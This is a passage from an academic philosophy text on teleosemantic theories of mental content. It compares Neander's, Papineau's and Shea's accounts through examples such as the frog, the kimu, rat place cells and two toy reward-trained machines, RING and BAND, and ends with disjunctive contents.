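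Neander's later theory is also hard to reconcile with the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this theory, a person's perceptual state for red misrepresents anything that isn't red. This can happen in colour blindness, but also in illusions of colour contrast, where the visual system is working normally. So the theory allows a perceptual state to be wrong without any malfunction. Neander could say that the visual system draws a kind of inference in these cases, but then it would be hard to deny that the frog's does too. The case for *dark speck* is stronger if it rests on what selection could have favoured and on the science of vision.

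#### Reaching past the retina

A frog responds to a dark speck by responding to the light that comes from it. Selection favoured the response to the light as well, so the basic rule would allow the frog's state to represent a pattern of light on the retina. Neander therefore adds a condition for systems that have the function of responding both to C and to a nearer cause, Q. The system's state represents C and not Q if the system has the function of responding to C by responding to Q, but not of responding to Q by responding to C. The frog responds to specks by responding to light, but not the reverse, so its state represents the speck.

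Neander applies this condition only to candidates that have already passed the basic rule. In her view, *fly* and *food* have not passed it, because the frog's visual system is not sensitive to either as such. The condition therefore does not move the content from specks out to flies, even though one could say that the frog responds to flies by responding to specks.

Martínez questions whether the facts about causes are clear enough to support this. What counts as the cause often depends on context. Lettvin and colleagues, whose 1959 study of the frog's eye gave philosophers their example, described a system for detecting "an accessible bug". If we can fairly say that the frog responds to bugs, *bug* passes the basic rule. The extra condition would then favour *bug* over *dark speck*, because the frog responds to bugs by responding to specks.

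Neander could insist that only the animal's exact powers of discrimination matter. But Martínez replies that this would pull the content back towards the retina. Suppose that an object affects a cell in the brain only by way of the light it reflects. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then guarantees that

I(object; cell) ≤ I(light; cell),

where I measures how much knowing about one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The cell carries at least as much information about the light as about the object. Neander's own notion of information is simply causation, so the inequality does not refute her rule, but it does show that discrimination alone will not single out the object. Her extra condition has to do that, and Shea complains that it is there only for that purpose.

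#### Similarity among states

The third approach Neander draws on, state-space semantics, treats the possible states of a system as points in a space and looks to their relative positions for their contents. This brings resemblance into a theory that so far relied on causes and functions. According to Martínez, Neander holds that a sensory system can have the function of responding to a whole range of values at once, through a set of states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the values. In the simplest case,

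v₁ is more like v₂ than like v₃ ↔ f(v₁) is more like f(v₂) than like f(v₃),

where f takes each state to the value it represents. This is a structural correspondence like the ones in Shea's definition, except that the relation involves three states rather than two.

Suppose an animal has states for lines tilted at 10, 20 and 40 degrees, but none of its ancestors saw a line tilted at 30. Under the basic rule, a state that occurs in response to such a line has no content, because selection cannot have favoured a response that never happened. But if the state lies between the states for 20 and 40 degrees, and selection favoured the arrangement as a whole, the state can represent a tilt of 30. Neander treats David Hume's puzzle of the missing shade of blue in the same way. In that puzzle, someone who has seen every shade of blue except one can still form an idea of it.

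Correspondences are easy to find, as the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade showed, but on Neander's account a correspondence matters only if the system has the function of producing it. Resemblances that meet this condition can make a content more precise or extend it to new cases.

### The kimu

The philosopher Paul Pietroski devised a story in 1992 to show that success-based theories assign the wrong contents. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives one of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The kimu enjoys this state, so it climbs the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The snorf, which eat kimu, hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads because it keeps the kimu that have it out of the valley, although they don't know this.

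Pietroski thinks the brain state obviously represents red. But approaching red things usually does a kimu no good. It helps only when it takes the kimu away from the snorf, so a success-based theory makes the content something like *no snorf this way*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds details that make this sound odd. A living kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk to it. Under Neander's rule the content is *red*, because the mechanism responds to red and no kimu has ever been sensitive to the absence of snorf.

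Millikan accepts *no snorf this way* and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. A tortoise could represent food in a certain direction, she says, even though nutritional value cannot affect its eyes. Papineau suspects that people who favour *red* are adding to the story by imagining a general visual system that could help a kimu find apples or avoid blood as well as climb hills. He agrees that such a creature might well represent red, since the content would be whatever condition ensured that all these activities succeeded. But if the brain state only keeps the kimu away from snorf, he sees little wrong with *no snorf this way*.

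But Papineau's account of the richer creature needs more detail. The fact that something is red does not guarantee that it is an apple or that the snorf are elsewhere. Red could be what one of several states contributes, as when "red", "round" and "on a tree" together lead the animal to an apple. A theorist would then have to work out what each state contributes, much as defenders of success semantics do with beliefs.

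Shea thinks that intuitions about such cases should carry little weight, partly because people can hardly help imagining that the kimu consciously see red. He describes a similar system without that distraction, in which a patch of light on the ground sets off an internal state and prey usually lands on the patch a moment later. The prey does not cause the state, but the state is a good guide to where the prey will be, so Shea says that it represents the prey's location. He says the same about the kimu. If they are as simple as the systems his theory covers, their state represents the direction that is free of snorf. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, a forthcoming article, instead sides with Neander and Pietroski about perception and finds Millikan's theory inadequate for animal signals too.

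The kimu would walk over to the red flag on either account, so that behavior doesn't show which account is correct. Only the account on which the state means *no snorf this way* explains the kimu's death as the result of a mistake. If the state means *red*, the kimu was right about the flag and dies anyway.

Shea makes this a general objection to Neander. A toad that moved to a place full of small, dark, moving things that are not flies would snap at them and go hungry. On Neander's theory its visual states would all be correct, so they could not explain why things went badly for it. Shea thinks contents are for explaining success and failure. He recognises that Neander instead wants to explain how a toad picks out its prey, but he thinks this question already assumes a difference between the thing the toad represents and the features it uses to detect that thing.

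Neander's theory can still explain why the toad goes hungry. The toad correctly detects dark specks, but in its new home dark specks are not food. In one respect this is more informative than saying that the toad wrongly represents flies, because it identifies what changed when the toad moved. But the explanation depends on a fact about the toad's surroundings rather than an error in the toad, which will not satisfy anyone who, like Shea, expects misrepresentation to explain failure.

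### The two rules applied to RING and BAND

Neither machine evolved, but *The Teleological Theory of Representation* allows that learning can also give rise to functions, so training can take the place of natural selection. Neander's rule has to be extended further, because it applies to perception and RING does arithmetic.

#### RING

Applying Papineau's rule to RING requires choosing a component first. Taken alone, the part that prints answers is like the heart. Its most immediate effect is to print the numeral that goes with the current state, and it does this just as well for 60 + 70 as for 10 + 20. This effect doesn't depend on any condition on the sum, so choosing this part gives state 30 no content about the sum. The frog's prey-catching system included both the neural state and the snap, and its equivalent in RING is the whole machine. The whole machine's function is to print the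 true sum, so choosing it gives state 30 the success-based content "the sum is 30".

This makes the 100 unrewarded answers in training false, which explains why they earned nothing. But it doesn't explain why every wrong answer from a healthy RING is exactly 100 too low. That pattern follows from the circle, which plays no part in fixing the content under Papineau's rule. If an engineer replaced the circle with a list of 10,000 problems and RING's answers to them, the contents would stay the same.

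Under Neander's rule, the content of state 30 depends on what makes a difference to whether it occurs. Changing the problem from 10 + 20 to 60 + 70 still produces state 30, while changing it to 10 + 21 produces state 31. So RING responds to the remainder, and state 30 has the structure-based content, "the sum leaves remainder 30". Training favoured this response because a remainder of 30 usually went with a sum of 30, just as dark specks usually went with food. Similarity among the states also supports this content. States 99 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, and the remainders 99 and 0 are neighbours in arithmetic modulo 100, but the ordinary numbers 99 and 0 are far apart.

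The order in which Neander applies her conditions matters again here. One could say that RING responds to a sum of 30 by responding to a remainder of 30, so if the condition for distant objects came first, it would favour "the sum is 30".

Neander's answer runs into a problem when RING moves from its training problems to all 10,000 possible pairs. RING answers 100 of these pairs with state 30, of which 31 add up to 30 and 69 add up to 130. All 100 answers would be correct by Neander's rule, but RING would earn no reward for 69 of them. Shea's example of the hungry toad raises the same problem.

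#### BAND

Under Papineau's rule, BAND's state has its success-based content, 50 to 89, whichever numbers set it off. Neander's rule gives an answer only once we know which numbers set off the state. Suppose again that these all come up equally often, and that training favoured the response to them because enough of the presses paid:

| Numbers that set off the state | Content by Papineau's rule | Presses based on a false state | Content by Neander's rule | Presses based on a false state |
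|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 79 | 50 to 89 | 25% | 40 to 79 | 0% |
| 40 to 89 | 50 to 89 | 20% | 40 to 89 | 0% |
| 50 to 89 | 50 to 89 | 0% | 50 to 89 | 0% |

Neander's rule yields the structure-based content in the top row, the success-based content in the bottom row, and a wider range that covers both in the middle row. The last column contains only zeros because a healthy machine of this kind always responds to the numbers that its state represents. The malfunction argument was meant to secure this result, but Shea objects to it, since a quarter of the presses in the top row go unrewarded.

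BAND also lets us state Bergman's objection to Papineau exactly. Suppose the machine is rewarded for every number from 50 to 89 except 52, 65 and 78, which correspond to poisonous flies in the frog's case. No other component has the job of screening these numbers out, so by Papineau's test the content becomes "from 50 to 89, but not 52, 65 or 78". This may be acceptable for a machine with an exact schedule of rewards, but a frog's prey can fail to benefit it in countless ways, so the list of exceptions would have no obvious end.

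By Neander's own standard, the similarity between the order of the cells and the order of the numbers does not count in the bottom row, where the numbers 50 to 89 set off activity in cells 40 to 79. Only one state in BAND affects the rewards, and the order of the cells makes no difference to what that state does, so training did not give the row the function of mirroring the order of the numbers. If the row as a whole had that function, with each cell standing for its own number, the state might instead represent 40 to 79, and the machine would be wrong whenever it met a number from 80 to 89.

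## Shea's requirement that the structure explain the success

Papineau's rule gives RING's circle no part in fixing content, and Neander's rule counts all of RING's answers as correct, including the 100 that earn no reward. Shea wants both the structure and the rewards to matter. On his theory, a structural correspondence can fix content only if the system uses it and this use helps explain how the system performs its task functions. A state can also get its content from a correlation, which in his sense means only that the state makes some condition in the world more likely.

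### From a correspondence to a content

Shea begins by asking which correspondences a system is in a position to use. Let V again be a relation among vehicles and H the matching relation among things in the world. The correspondence is exploitable if and only if

1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and
2. H and the things it relates matter to the system, given its task functions.

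Processing is systematically sensitive to V if V makes the same kind of difference to what happens next whichever vehicles stand in it. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade fail this condition because nobody's processing is sensitive to the arbitrary relations that match them with India. The Survey of India's maps meet both conditions because people readily see distances on paper and the colonial government cared about distances on the ground.

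An exploitable correspondence between a relation V on vehicles and a relation H on other things fixes content if it also directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. The fact that V holds between two vehicles then represents that H holds between the two corresponding things.

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in one particular area, such as the top right corner of a box. Having these cells does not by itself give the rat a map, because the rat could learn to pull a lever whenever a certain cell fires without using any relation between that cell and the others. The cells are not arranged in the brain in the same order as the places. But cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting, they fire in sequences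 that trace routes it has taken, and before it moves, they trace the route it is about to take.

Shea supposes that the rat plans with these sequences. Several run towards the food, and the rat follows the one that takes the least time. Here V is co-activation and H is nearness. The rat's processing is sensitive to V because it compares how long the sequences take, and H matters because a short route is an efficient way to reach food. The match between V and H helps to explain how the rat gets to the food from many starting points, and why learning preserved this way of choosing a route. So the co-activation of two cells represents that two places are close together.

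Each cell usually represents a place because of a correlation, since it fires when the rat is there. But the structure can also determine which place a cell represents. If a new cell joined the network without responding to any place, it would represent a location because of its links to other cells, much as an unlabelled dot on a map does.

The requirement that the explanation be unmediated rules out many rival contents. In a reply to critics, Shea imagines a cell that fires at location L, where there is also a black dot on the floor. The cell's firing makes it more likely that the rat is at L and that there is a dot nearby. But the rat reached the food because it set off in the right direction from L. The dot can help explain this only if we add that it is a sign of L, so the explanation is mediated. The same reasoning applies to relations. Even if co-activation matched differences in light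 intensity more closely than it matched distances, distance would be the better candidate, because it is distance that makes a route short.

Frances Egan objects in a review that Shea secures determinate contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations, meaning the interests of whoever is explaining. Shea answers that his test concerns causes, and that being at L caused the rat's success regardless of who is asking. This is a good answer about the dot, but it is less helpful when two properties of the same object are equally plausible causes, as with the frog.

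On Shea's theory, content also depends on details of the mechanism that recordings of place cells may not reveal. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes a system that lists the pairs of places the rat has moved between. Co-activation might help to add pairs to the list, but the rat would plan its routes from the list itself. Shea agrees that co-activation would not represent nearness in such a rat, and that much of his evidence fits this system too. He also concedes to the neuroscientist John Krakauer that there is not yet conclusive evidence that these sequences guide the rat's behaviour. Place cells therefore illustrate the theory's requirement, but it is less certain that they meet it.

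### Structures that nothing uses

One can find a structure in the alarm calls of vervet monkeys too. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are usually higher than snakes. Let V be the relation that the eagle call has to the leopard and snake calls, and that the leopard call has to the snake call. V then corresponds to "is usually higher than". But a monkey responds to the sound of the call it hears and does not compare it with the other two. The correspondence therefore fails the first condition and contributes nothing to the calls' contents, which come from correlations with the three predators.

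Here V is an arbitrary list of pairs, but a more natural relation can fail in the same way. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies systematically with the nectar's direction. Other bees take their direction from one dance at a time, and nothing they do depends on how one dance differs from another. Shea concludes that the relation between dances does not represent anything. The system is still useful because a slightly inaccurate dance sends the bees in roughly the right direction.

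Artiga describes testing whether a system uses a relation by changing the relation while keeping each vehicle matched to the same thing in the world. If a drug made the cell in the cricket's ear fire 100 times faster for ultrasound, rather than 50 times, the cricket would escape from bats just as well, so it does not use the ratio between the firing rates.

BAND gives the same result. If an engineer shuffled its 100 cells along the row but kept all their connections, the same numbers would set off the same cells. The machine would press the lever on the same occasions and earn the same rewards, because nothing in BAND is sensitive to the cells' order. On Shea's theory, the row's order therefore doesn't make the structure-based content "the number is from 40 to 79" a candidate, so there is no conflict between structure and success.

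BAND's state has to get its content from a correlation instead. Suppose the numbers 40 to 79 trigger it and all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common. The state then makes it more likely that the number is from 50 to 89 and certain that it is from 40 to 79. On Shea's account the content is "the number is from 50 to 89", even though the other correlation is stronger, because only the correlation with 50 to 89 explains the rewards without mediation. Papineau's rule gave the same content.

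Even a structure that a system does use may not conflict with success. A variant of BAND could receive two numbers, each of which activates one cell, and earn a reward for picking the greater number by checking which cell is further to the right. The order of the cells would then matter, and a cell's being to the right of another would represent that its number is the greater one. This holds whether the number 60 activates cell 60 or cell 50, as long as all the numbers shift by the same amount. The order determines what the relation between the cells represents, and correlations determine which number goes with which cell.

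### The step from 99 to 0

RING is a harder case because it does use its structure. If an engineer shuffled the states around the circle, moving 70 steps from state 60 would usually lead to the wrong place. The closest parallel in Shea's book is a driverless car that Cummins invented, which steers with a pin in a slotted card. As the car moves forward, the pin moves a corresponding distance along the slot, whose bends match the bends in the track. The car uses distances on the card to keep track of distances on the ground, and RING uses distances around its circle in a similar way.

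RING's processing is therefore sensitive to the relation "is so many steps clockwise from". This relation matches the addition of remainders and, for sums below 100, ordinary addition. We have to ask which match explains the rewards.

The two matches differ only when RING steps from state 99 to state 0. In training it took this step only in the 100 problems with sums of 100 or more, and none of those answers earned a reward. If the states had formed a straight line instead of a circle, RING would still have earned its 900 rewards. The machine treats the step from 99 to 0 like any other, so its processing is sensitive to that step, but the step does not help explain the rewards. By Shea's rule, RING therefore does not exploit it in the way that fixes content. The other 99 steps match ordinary addition, so state 30 has the success-based content, "the sum is 30".

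Remainders could still appear in an explanation of the rewards, but only if we added that most of the sums in training were below 100. Similarly, the black dot on the floor explains the rat's success only because it is a sign of something else.

A defender of the structure-based content might reply that Shea allows contents to extend beyond the cases that occurred during learning. In one of his examples, people learn to report how many items they have just seen or heard, but by chance they are never given exactly seven. The brain state for seven still represents seven items, because it belongs to the same series as the states for other numbers. The defender could argue that the step from 99 to 0 gets its content from the other steps in the same way. But the learners had no feedback about seven, whereas RING took the step from 99 to 0 on 100 occasions and was never rewarded for it.

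This answer would not be available if RING had trained only on the 900 problems with sums below 100. Both correspondences would then have held every time, and every answer would have earned a reward. Shea thinks that causal explanation can distinguish even properties that always occur together. For example, being small and black does not nourish a frog, even if everything small and black is a fly. So he could look at how the checker works. If it compares whole sums, the sum causes the reward, and if it compares only the last two digits, the remainder does. Two machines with identical circles and reward histories could then have different contents because their checkers differed in a way that never showed up in training.

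### Correspondences that hold only roughly

If state 30 represents the sum, the correspondence that fixes its content failed in a tenth of the training problems. A strict definition of structural correspondence would rule this out, as it would a map with one misplaced dot. Shea calls the strict definition an idealisation. A delay between two of a rat's place cells might correspond to a distance of 1 cm when the two places are slightly further apart. The correspondence is then approximately instantiated, and it can still explain why the rat chooses a nearly optimal route.

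Allowing approximation adds many candidates, because delays could correspond to distances on countless scales. Shea compares them by how closely each correspondence held on the occasions that explain the task function. A closer fit generally makes a better candidate, but not always, because the degree of fit should match how often the behaviour led to the feedback that preserved it. In RING's training, the correspondence with ordinary addition held 90% of the time, and 90% of the answers earned a reward. The correspondence with remainders held 100% of the time, so by this standard it fits too closely.

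The fit has to match the rewards on each occasion as well as on average. When the numbers 40 to 89 set off BAND's state, both contents are true 80% of the time, and 80% of the presses are rewarded. But the structure-based content is true of 40 to 49, when pressing is not rewarded, and false of 80 to 89, when it is. Shea treats fit as a secondary consideration, for choosing among correspondences that already involve the right causes.

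He also suggests asking how the chance of success would change if a correspondence held more or less accurately. He applies this test to an experiment in which people learned to adjust pictures of birds that varied in leg length and neck length. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched differences in the two features combined. A closer match with leg length alone would help people less than a closer match with both features, and a closer match with the overall size of the picture would hardly help at all.

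For RING, we can apply the test by changing the mix of 1,000 training problems:

| Problems with sums below 100 | Ordinary addition holds | Addition of remainders holds | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 950 | 950 | 1,000 | 950 |

The rewards rise and fall with the fit to ordinary addition, while the fit to remainders stays the same. A worn part could worsen the fit to remainders, but RING would lose a reward only on problems where the wear also worsened the fit to ordinary addition.

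Shea thus assigns the same content as Papineau, but his explanation of it includes the circle. This helps explain the pattern of errors that Papineau's rule left unexplained, because RING goes wrong exactly where the circle stops corresponding to ordinary addition. If an engineer replaced the circle with a list of answers, the content could stay the same, but it would have to come from correlations alone.

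The verdict changes if the engineer instead adds the part that prints a "1" when the machine passes state 99. Once this new machine has earned rewards for large sums, the step from 99 to 0 helps to explain those rewards, and state 30 comes to represent the last two digits. The structural theorist objects that state 30 represented them all along. Shea can reply that the old circle had only a potentially exploitable correspondence, which a small change would allow the machine to use. Such a correspondence could be valuable to a system without yet giving its states content.

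### What remains indeterminate

Shea thinks his conditions sometimes leave more than one possible content. In the frog's case they exclude *dark speck* and count against a content as broad as *object worth eating*. The frog has other mechanisms for catching other prey, and giving all their states the same content would hide what each mechanism contributes. But being a fly and being a flying nutritious object seem to explain the frog's success equally well, so the content is indeterminate between them. Even *fly* is not fully precise, since it might cover only one order of insects or also include other flying invertebrates, and it might group them by descent or by shared features.

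Similar questions remain open about place cells, which might represent absolute locations, locations relative to landmarks, or locations relative to one another. In each case, co-activation might represent either absolute or relative distances. General facts about causal explanation may favour some of these options, but Shea expects that several could remain.

Shea offers two readings of this remaining indeterminacy. The first is that the frog's state carries both contents, *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, and we can use either to explain what the frog does. The second is that the state represents a single property close to both, which our language can't name because it is too precise in the wrong places. The content is then determinate, and only our descriptions of it are approximate or disjunctive. Shea declines to choose between the two and says that this much indeterminacy is unobjectionable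 in such a simple system.

The two readings differ when a frog snaps at a fly with no food value. Under content pluralism, the frog's state has both contents, so it is correct under *fly* and incorrect under *flying nutritious object*. If the state instead represents one unnamed property, it is either correct or incorrect, although we may be unable to say which. Shea thinks an unnamed property is unlikely in the frog's case but possible for locations. One would be hard to find in RING, because arithmetic already describes both the sum and the remainder exactly. Appealing to the limits of language would therefore not help if the two contents ever explained the rewards equally well.

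### Contents that have to match

In a system with several parts, what one state represents can limit what another represents. Shea illustrates this with a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which macaques watched moving red and green dots on a screen. A yellow square or a blue cross on the screen indicated whether colour or motion counted on that trial. When colour counted, the monkey had to look at a red circle if most dots were red and at a green circle if most were green. When motion counted, it had to look left or right, whichever way most dots were moving. The monkey got juice for a correct choice.

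Activity in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about both colour and motion on every trial. The cue determined which kind of information drove the choice. In Shea's simplified model, a state R1 occurs when the dots are mainly red, and a state C1 occurs when colour counts. Each has two candidate contents:

- R1 could represent (a) that the majority of the dots are red, or (b) that the colour density on the screen is predominantly red.
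- C1 could represent (a) that the reward depends on the colour of the majority of the dots, or (b) that it depends on the predominant colour density.

Either content of R1 could help to explain how the monkey gets its juice, and so could either content of C1. But not every combination works:

| R1 | C1 | If both are true, does looking at the red circle earn juice? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) majority of dots | (a) majority of dots | Yes |
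| (a) majority of dots | (b) colour density | Not always |
| (b) colour density | (a) majority of dots | Not always |
| (b) colour density | (b) colour density | Yes |

A screen with 60 small red dots and 40 large green ones shows why the second row fails. Most of the dots are red, but there is more green on the screen. If the reward depends on colour density, a monkey that looks at the red circle gets nothing, even though both of its states are true. Shea therefore pairs (a) with (a) or (b) with (b). Giving each state the content "(a) or (b)" would bring the bad combinations back, and Shea also thinks that disjunctive properties seldom figure in causal explanations.

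The indeterminacy thus belongs to the whole system, which has two acceptable interpretations. Choosing a content for R1 also settles the content of C1. RING has the same feature if we ignore its numerals and consider only the ways of pairing its states with remainders. Multiplying every state's number by 3 preserves addition, but using different multipliers for different states can fail to. If we multiply by 3 for state 60 and by 1 for state 70, the remainders are 80 and 70, which add to 50 modulo 100. The state numbers 60 and 70 add to 30 modulo 100, and neither multiplier pairs state 30 with 50.

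Shea makes the general point in his reply to Egan that the conditions a system's states represent must fit together in the same way as the steps of its computation. The more parts a system has, the more candidate contents this requirement can rule out, which is one reason he expects complex systems to have more determinate contents than the frog.

### Doubts about structure and success

Artiga sets aside how content is fixed and asks whether using a structure is what makes something a clear case of representation. Shea's definition of structural representation is stricter than those that also cover detectors or learned associations, because it requires some part of the system to be sensitive to the relation among vehicles. A proposed mechanism for how the brain tracks which features belong to the same object would meet this requirement. Neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in time with each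 other when one object has both features, and other neurons respond to the shared timing.

A rat can even use place cells to plan a route through places where it isn't. Artiga suspects that these examples are convincing because of features such as sensitivity to relations and use in planning. Structural correspondence may add little, because even detectors have it. The other features can also occur separately, so structural representation may not be a single natural kind. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that structure makes a state a representation, but less of one for a theory like Shea's, which also allows content to come from correlations.

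Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that a system can use several correspondences at once and check them against each other. Suppose RING had a second circle, with seven states, that recorded the sum's remainder after division by 7. For 60 + 70, the second circle would stop at 4, because 130 leaves remainder 4. If state 30 represents the sum, the two circles conflict, because 30 leaves remainder 2. A machine that withheld its answer whenever the circles conflicted would avoid the error. If state 30 represents only the last two digits, there is no conflict, because 130 ends in 30 and leaves remainder 4. A machine that used this check would therefore give us a further reason to say that state 30 represents the sum, based on its internal workings as well as its rewards.

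Robert Rupert (2021), in a review of the book, questions the central place Shea gives to success. He thinks cognitive science aims to explain why behaviour differs from what we would expect by chance, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. For example, people shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Writing "lamp" is hardly a success or a failure. He also doubts that brain processes are tidy enough to compute definite functions with definite correct outputs, particularly in higher cognition.

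Shea replies that success in his sense means performing a task function, so it need not be good, and stabbing someone can be a success. He adds that explanations of priming, as in the "lamp" example, rely on properties of the vehicles rather than on their contents. Delusions, which Rupert also mentions, fit the theory more directly, because people with delusions run into trouble partly by misrepresenting the world.

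The content we attribute to RING depends heavily on what we want to explain. We can predict every numeral RING prints from the remainder, but we need the sum to explain which answers earn a reward. Rupert proposes a statistical approach in which learning, past correlations and other factors can each account for part of a system's behaviour. This approach could accommodate both facts about RING, but we would still need another standard to decide whether its answer to 60 + 70 is a mistake.

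## Assigning a disjunctive content

Neander's rule gives RING's state 30 the content "the sum leaves remainder 30", while Papineau and Shea both give it "the sum is 30". A theorist who does not want either structure or success to override the other could give the vehicle the single content "A or B", where A is the structure-based content and B is the success-based content.

This rule assigns a content whenever structure and success each supply one, and it still counts some states as mistakes. When a worn part makes RING answer 20 + 30 with state 51, both contents are false, so the disjunction is false. But the rule tends to count fewer states as mistakes, and it can exclude the mistakes that explain why a system fails.

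### Why adding an alternative reduces error

Let R mean that the vehicle occurs. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(A or B | R) = P(A | R) + P(B and not A | R).

The last term cannot be less than zero, so

P(A or B | R) ≥ P(A | R).

The same holds with B on the right-hand side. Shea cites this inequality in explaining why any two candidate contents give rise to a third, their disjunction. A theorist who judged contents only by how often they were true would never have a reason to leave out an alternative.

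Each further alternative has the same effect, and a disjunction that includes every cause of a state makes error impossible, as happened with Joan's belief about cats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the best-known formulation of this disjunction problem comes from Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". If both dogs and blows to the head can cause a mental symbol, a causal theory has to explain why the symbol means *dog* rather than *dog or blow to the head*.

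Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* quotes a 1987 passage in which Fodor requires a theory to allow both for symbols that mean "A or B" and for symbols that mean only "A" and are false when B causes them. A theory therefore needs some way to distinguish the two kinds. The rule that joins structure and success with "or" has none, because it treats a symbol as meaning "A or B" whenever structure and success disagree.

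An assigned content can include unwanted alternatives even when nobody makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which might make someone think of a dog. The question causes the thought, but the thought is neither false nor partly about the question.

Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories, and 240 combinations of them, to see whether causes and probabilities alone could rule out disjunctive contents. One theory chooses the content with the highest P(content | R). Since P(A or B | R) is never less than P(A | R), this theory never chooses A over "A or B". Another chooses the content with the highest P(R | content). If A and B cannot both be true, P(R | A or B) is a weighted average of P(R | A) and P(R | B), so this theory never ranks the disjunction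 above both A and B.

But the reversed theory cannot imply that the state represents a dog rather than the light that reaches the viewer's retina, because the light predicts the state at least as well. Roche and Sober find that none of the 248 theories can both exclude the disjunction and assign content about something beyond the retina. This suggests that a theory of content needs something besides probabilities, such as functions or explanation.

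### The verdicts on RING and BAND

For RING, the disjunctive rule gives the structure-based content again, not a compromise. If the sum is 30, it also leaves remainder 30, so "the sum leaves remainder 30 or the sum is 30" is true in exactly the same problems as "the sum leaves remainder 30". With this content, all 1,000 training answers are correct, including the 100 that earned no reward, so the disjunctive content cannot explain those failures any better than Neander's content can.

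The same thing happens whenever one content entails the other, because the disjunction is then equivalent to the weaker one. It can also happen in practice without entailment. If every fly around a pond is small, dark and moving, a frog's state with the content *fly or dark speck* is correct on the same occasions as one with the content *dark speck*.

A rule that joined the contents with "and" would have the opposite bias. "The sum leaves remainder 30 and the sum is 30" is equivalent to "the sum is 30", which is the success-based content. So anyone who chooses "or" to be impartial needs a reason for not choosing "and", and it isn't enough that structure and success both matter.

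In BAND neither content entails the other, so the disjunction differs from both. It is true of every number from 40 to 89:

| Content of BAND's state | Numbers that make it true | Of these, numbers for which pressing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-based: 40 to 79 | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Success-based: 50 to 89 | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Disjunctive: 40 to 89 | 50 | 40 (80%) |

Here the disjunctive content does at least as well as the structure-based content on both measures that Bergman discusses, how often a state is true and how valuable a true state is. It is true at least as often, and the only numbers it adds, 80 to 89, are ones for which pressing is beneficial. If the numbers 40 to 89 set off the state equally often, the disjunctive content is always true, while the structure-based content is true only 80% of the time.

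The disjunctive content explains failure less well than the success-based content, though. When the number is 45, the disjunctive content is true, yet pressing the lever earns nothing. A healthy BAND presses only when the state is true, whether the numbers that set off the state are 40 to 79, 40 to 89 or 50 to 89, as was also the case under Neander's rule. The disjunction therefore cannot explain any of a healthy BAND's unrewarded presses.

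Training can also favour a narrower response than the disjunction describes. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, identify circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to form a belief with the content "X" rather than "X or Y". BAND can illustrate how penalties might do this. A machine that presses for 40 to 89 currently earns as much as one that presses for 50 to 89, because wasted presses are not penalised. If each wasted press lost the machine one reward, the first machine would earn 30 over the 100 numbers and the second would earn 40. Training would favour the second machine, but the rule would still give its state the content "from 40 to 89" as long as the row supplied the structure-based content.

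### Whether disjunctive properties explain anything

Shea also objects that contents have to figure in causal explanations of what a system achieves, and disjunctive properties seldom do. This objection does not depend on how often a state is true. Suppose a species of frog evolved its snap by catching just three species of fly. One could say that its neural state represents "a fly of the first, second or third species", but the content *fly* better explains how the snap helped.

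Shea also requires a state to raise the probability of a condition for a single reason. The frog's state makes a fly more likely because of how flies look and move. It makes "a fly of the first, second or third species" more likely only because of three extra facts, namely that each species is a kind of fly. Shea says disjunctive properties are also poor candidates for content on Millikan's theory, since it too derives contents from causal explanations.

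Theories of causation face a related difficulty. Hitchcock's (1993) *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* proposes a new theory because the problem of disjunctive factors "haunts" existing probabilistic ones. BAND illustrates the difficulty. If a fifth of the numbers that make "40 to 89" true lie between 40 and 49, pressing pays 80% of the time. If half of them do, it pays only 50% of the time. The effect of the disjunctive condition therefore depends on the mix of cases it covers, whereas a number from 50 to 89 always makes pressing pay. But the structure-based content has the same weakness, because it also covers the numbers 40 to 49.

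It is a mistake to reject a content just because its description contains "or". "From 40 to 79 or from 50 to 89" means the same as "from 40 to 89", which is an ordinary range. Conversely, a description without "or" can be equivalent to a disjunction. For RING, "the sum leaves remainder 30 when divided by 100" is equivalent to "the sum is 30 or 130", because two numbers from 0 to 99 add up to at most 198. The objection would have been much stronger if BAND's structure had given 10 to 19 and its rewards had given 70 to 79, because the disjunction would then have been two separate ranges with nothing obvious in common.

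A theorist who relies on this objection needs a way to tell natural properties from artificial ones. Fodor suggested that theories based on selection cannot exclude contents such as "mosquito or pellet". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* replies that he could just as well have said "mosquito or flying pig". Following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, it treats such cases as part of a general philosophical problem about properties like "grue". In one version, something is grue if it is green and is examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, but nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. If every science has to exclude properties like this, a theory of content can hardly be faulted for lacking its own way to do so.

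This defence helps theories that exclude artificial disjunctions, but it does not improve the rule for RING and BAND. Both "leaves remainder 30" and "from 40 to 89" are natural enough, but they fail on Shea's theory because they include conditions that did not help to produce the rewards: sums of 130 in RING, and the numbers 40 to 49 in BAND.

#### Combinations that do not match

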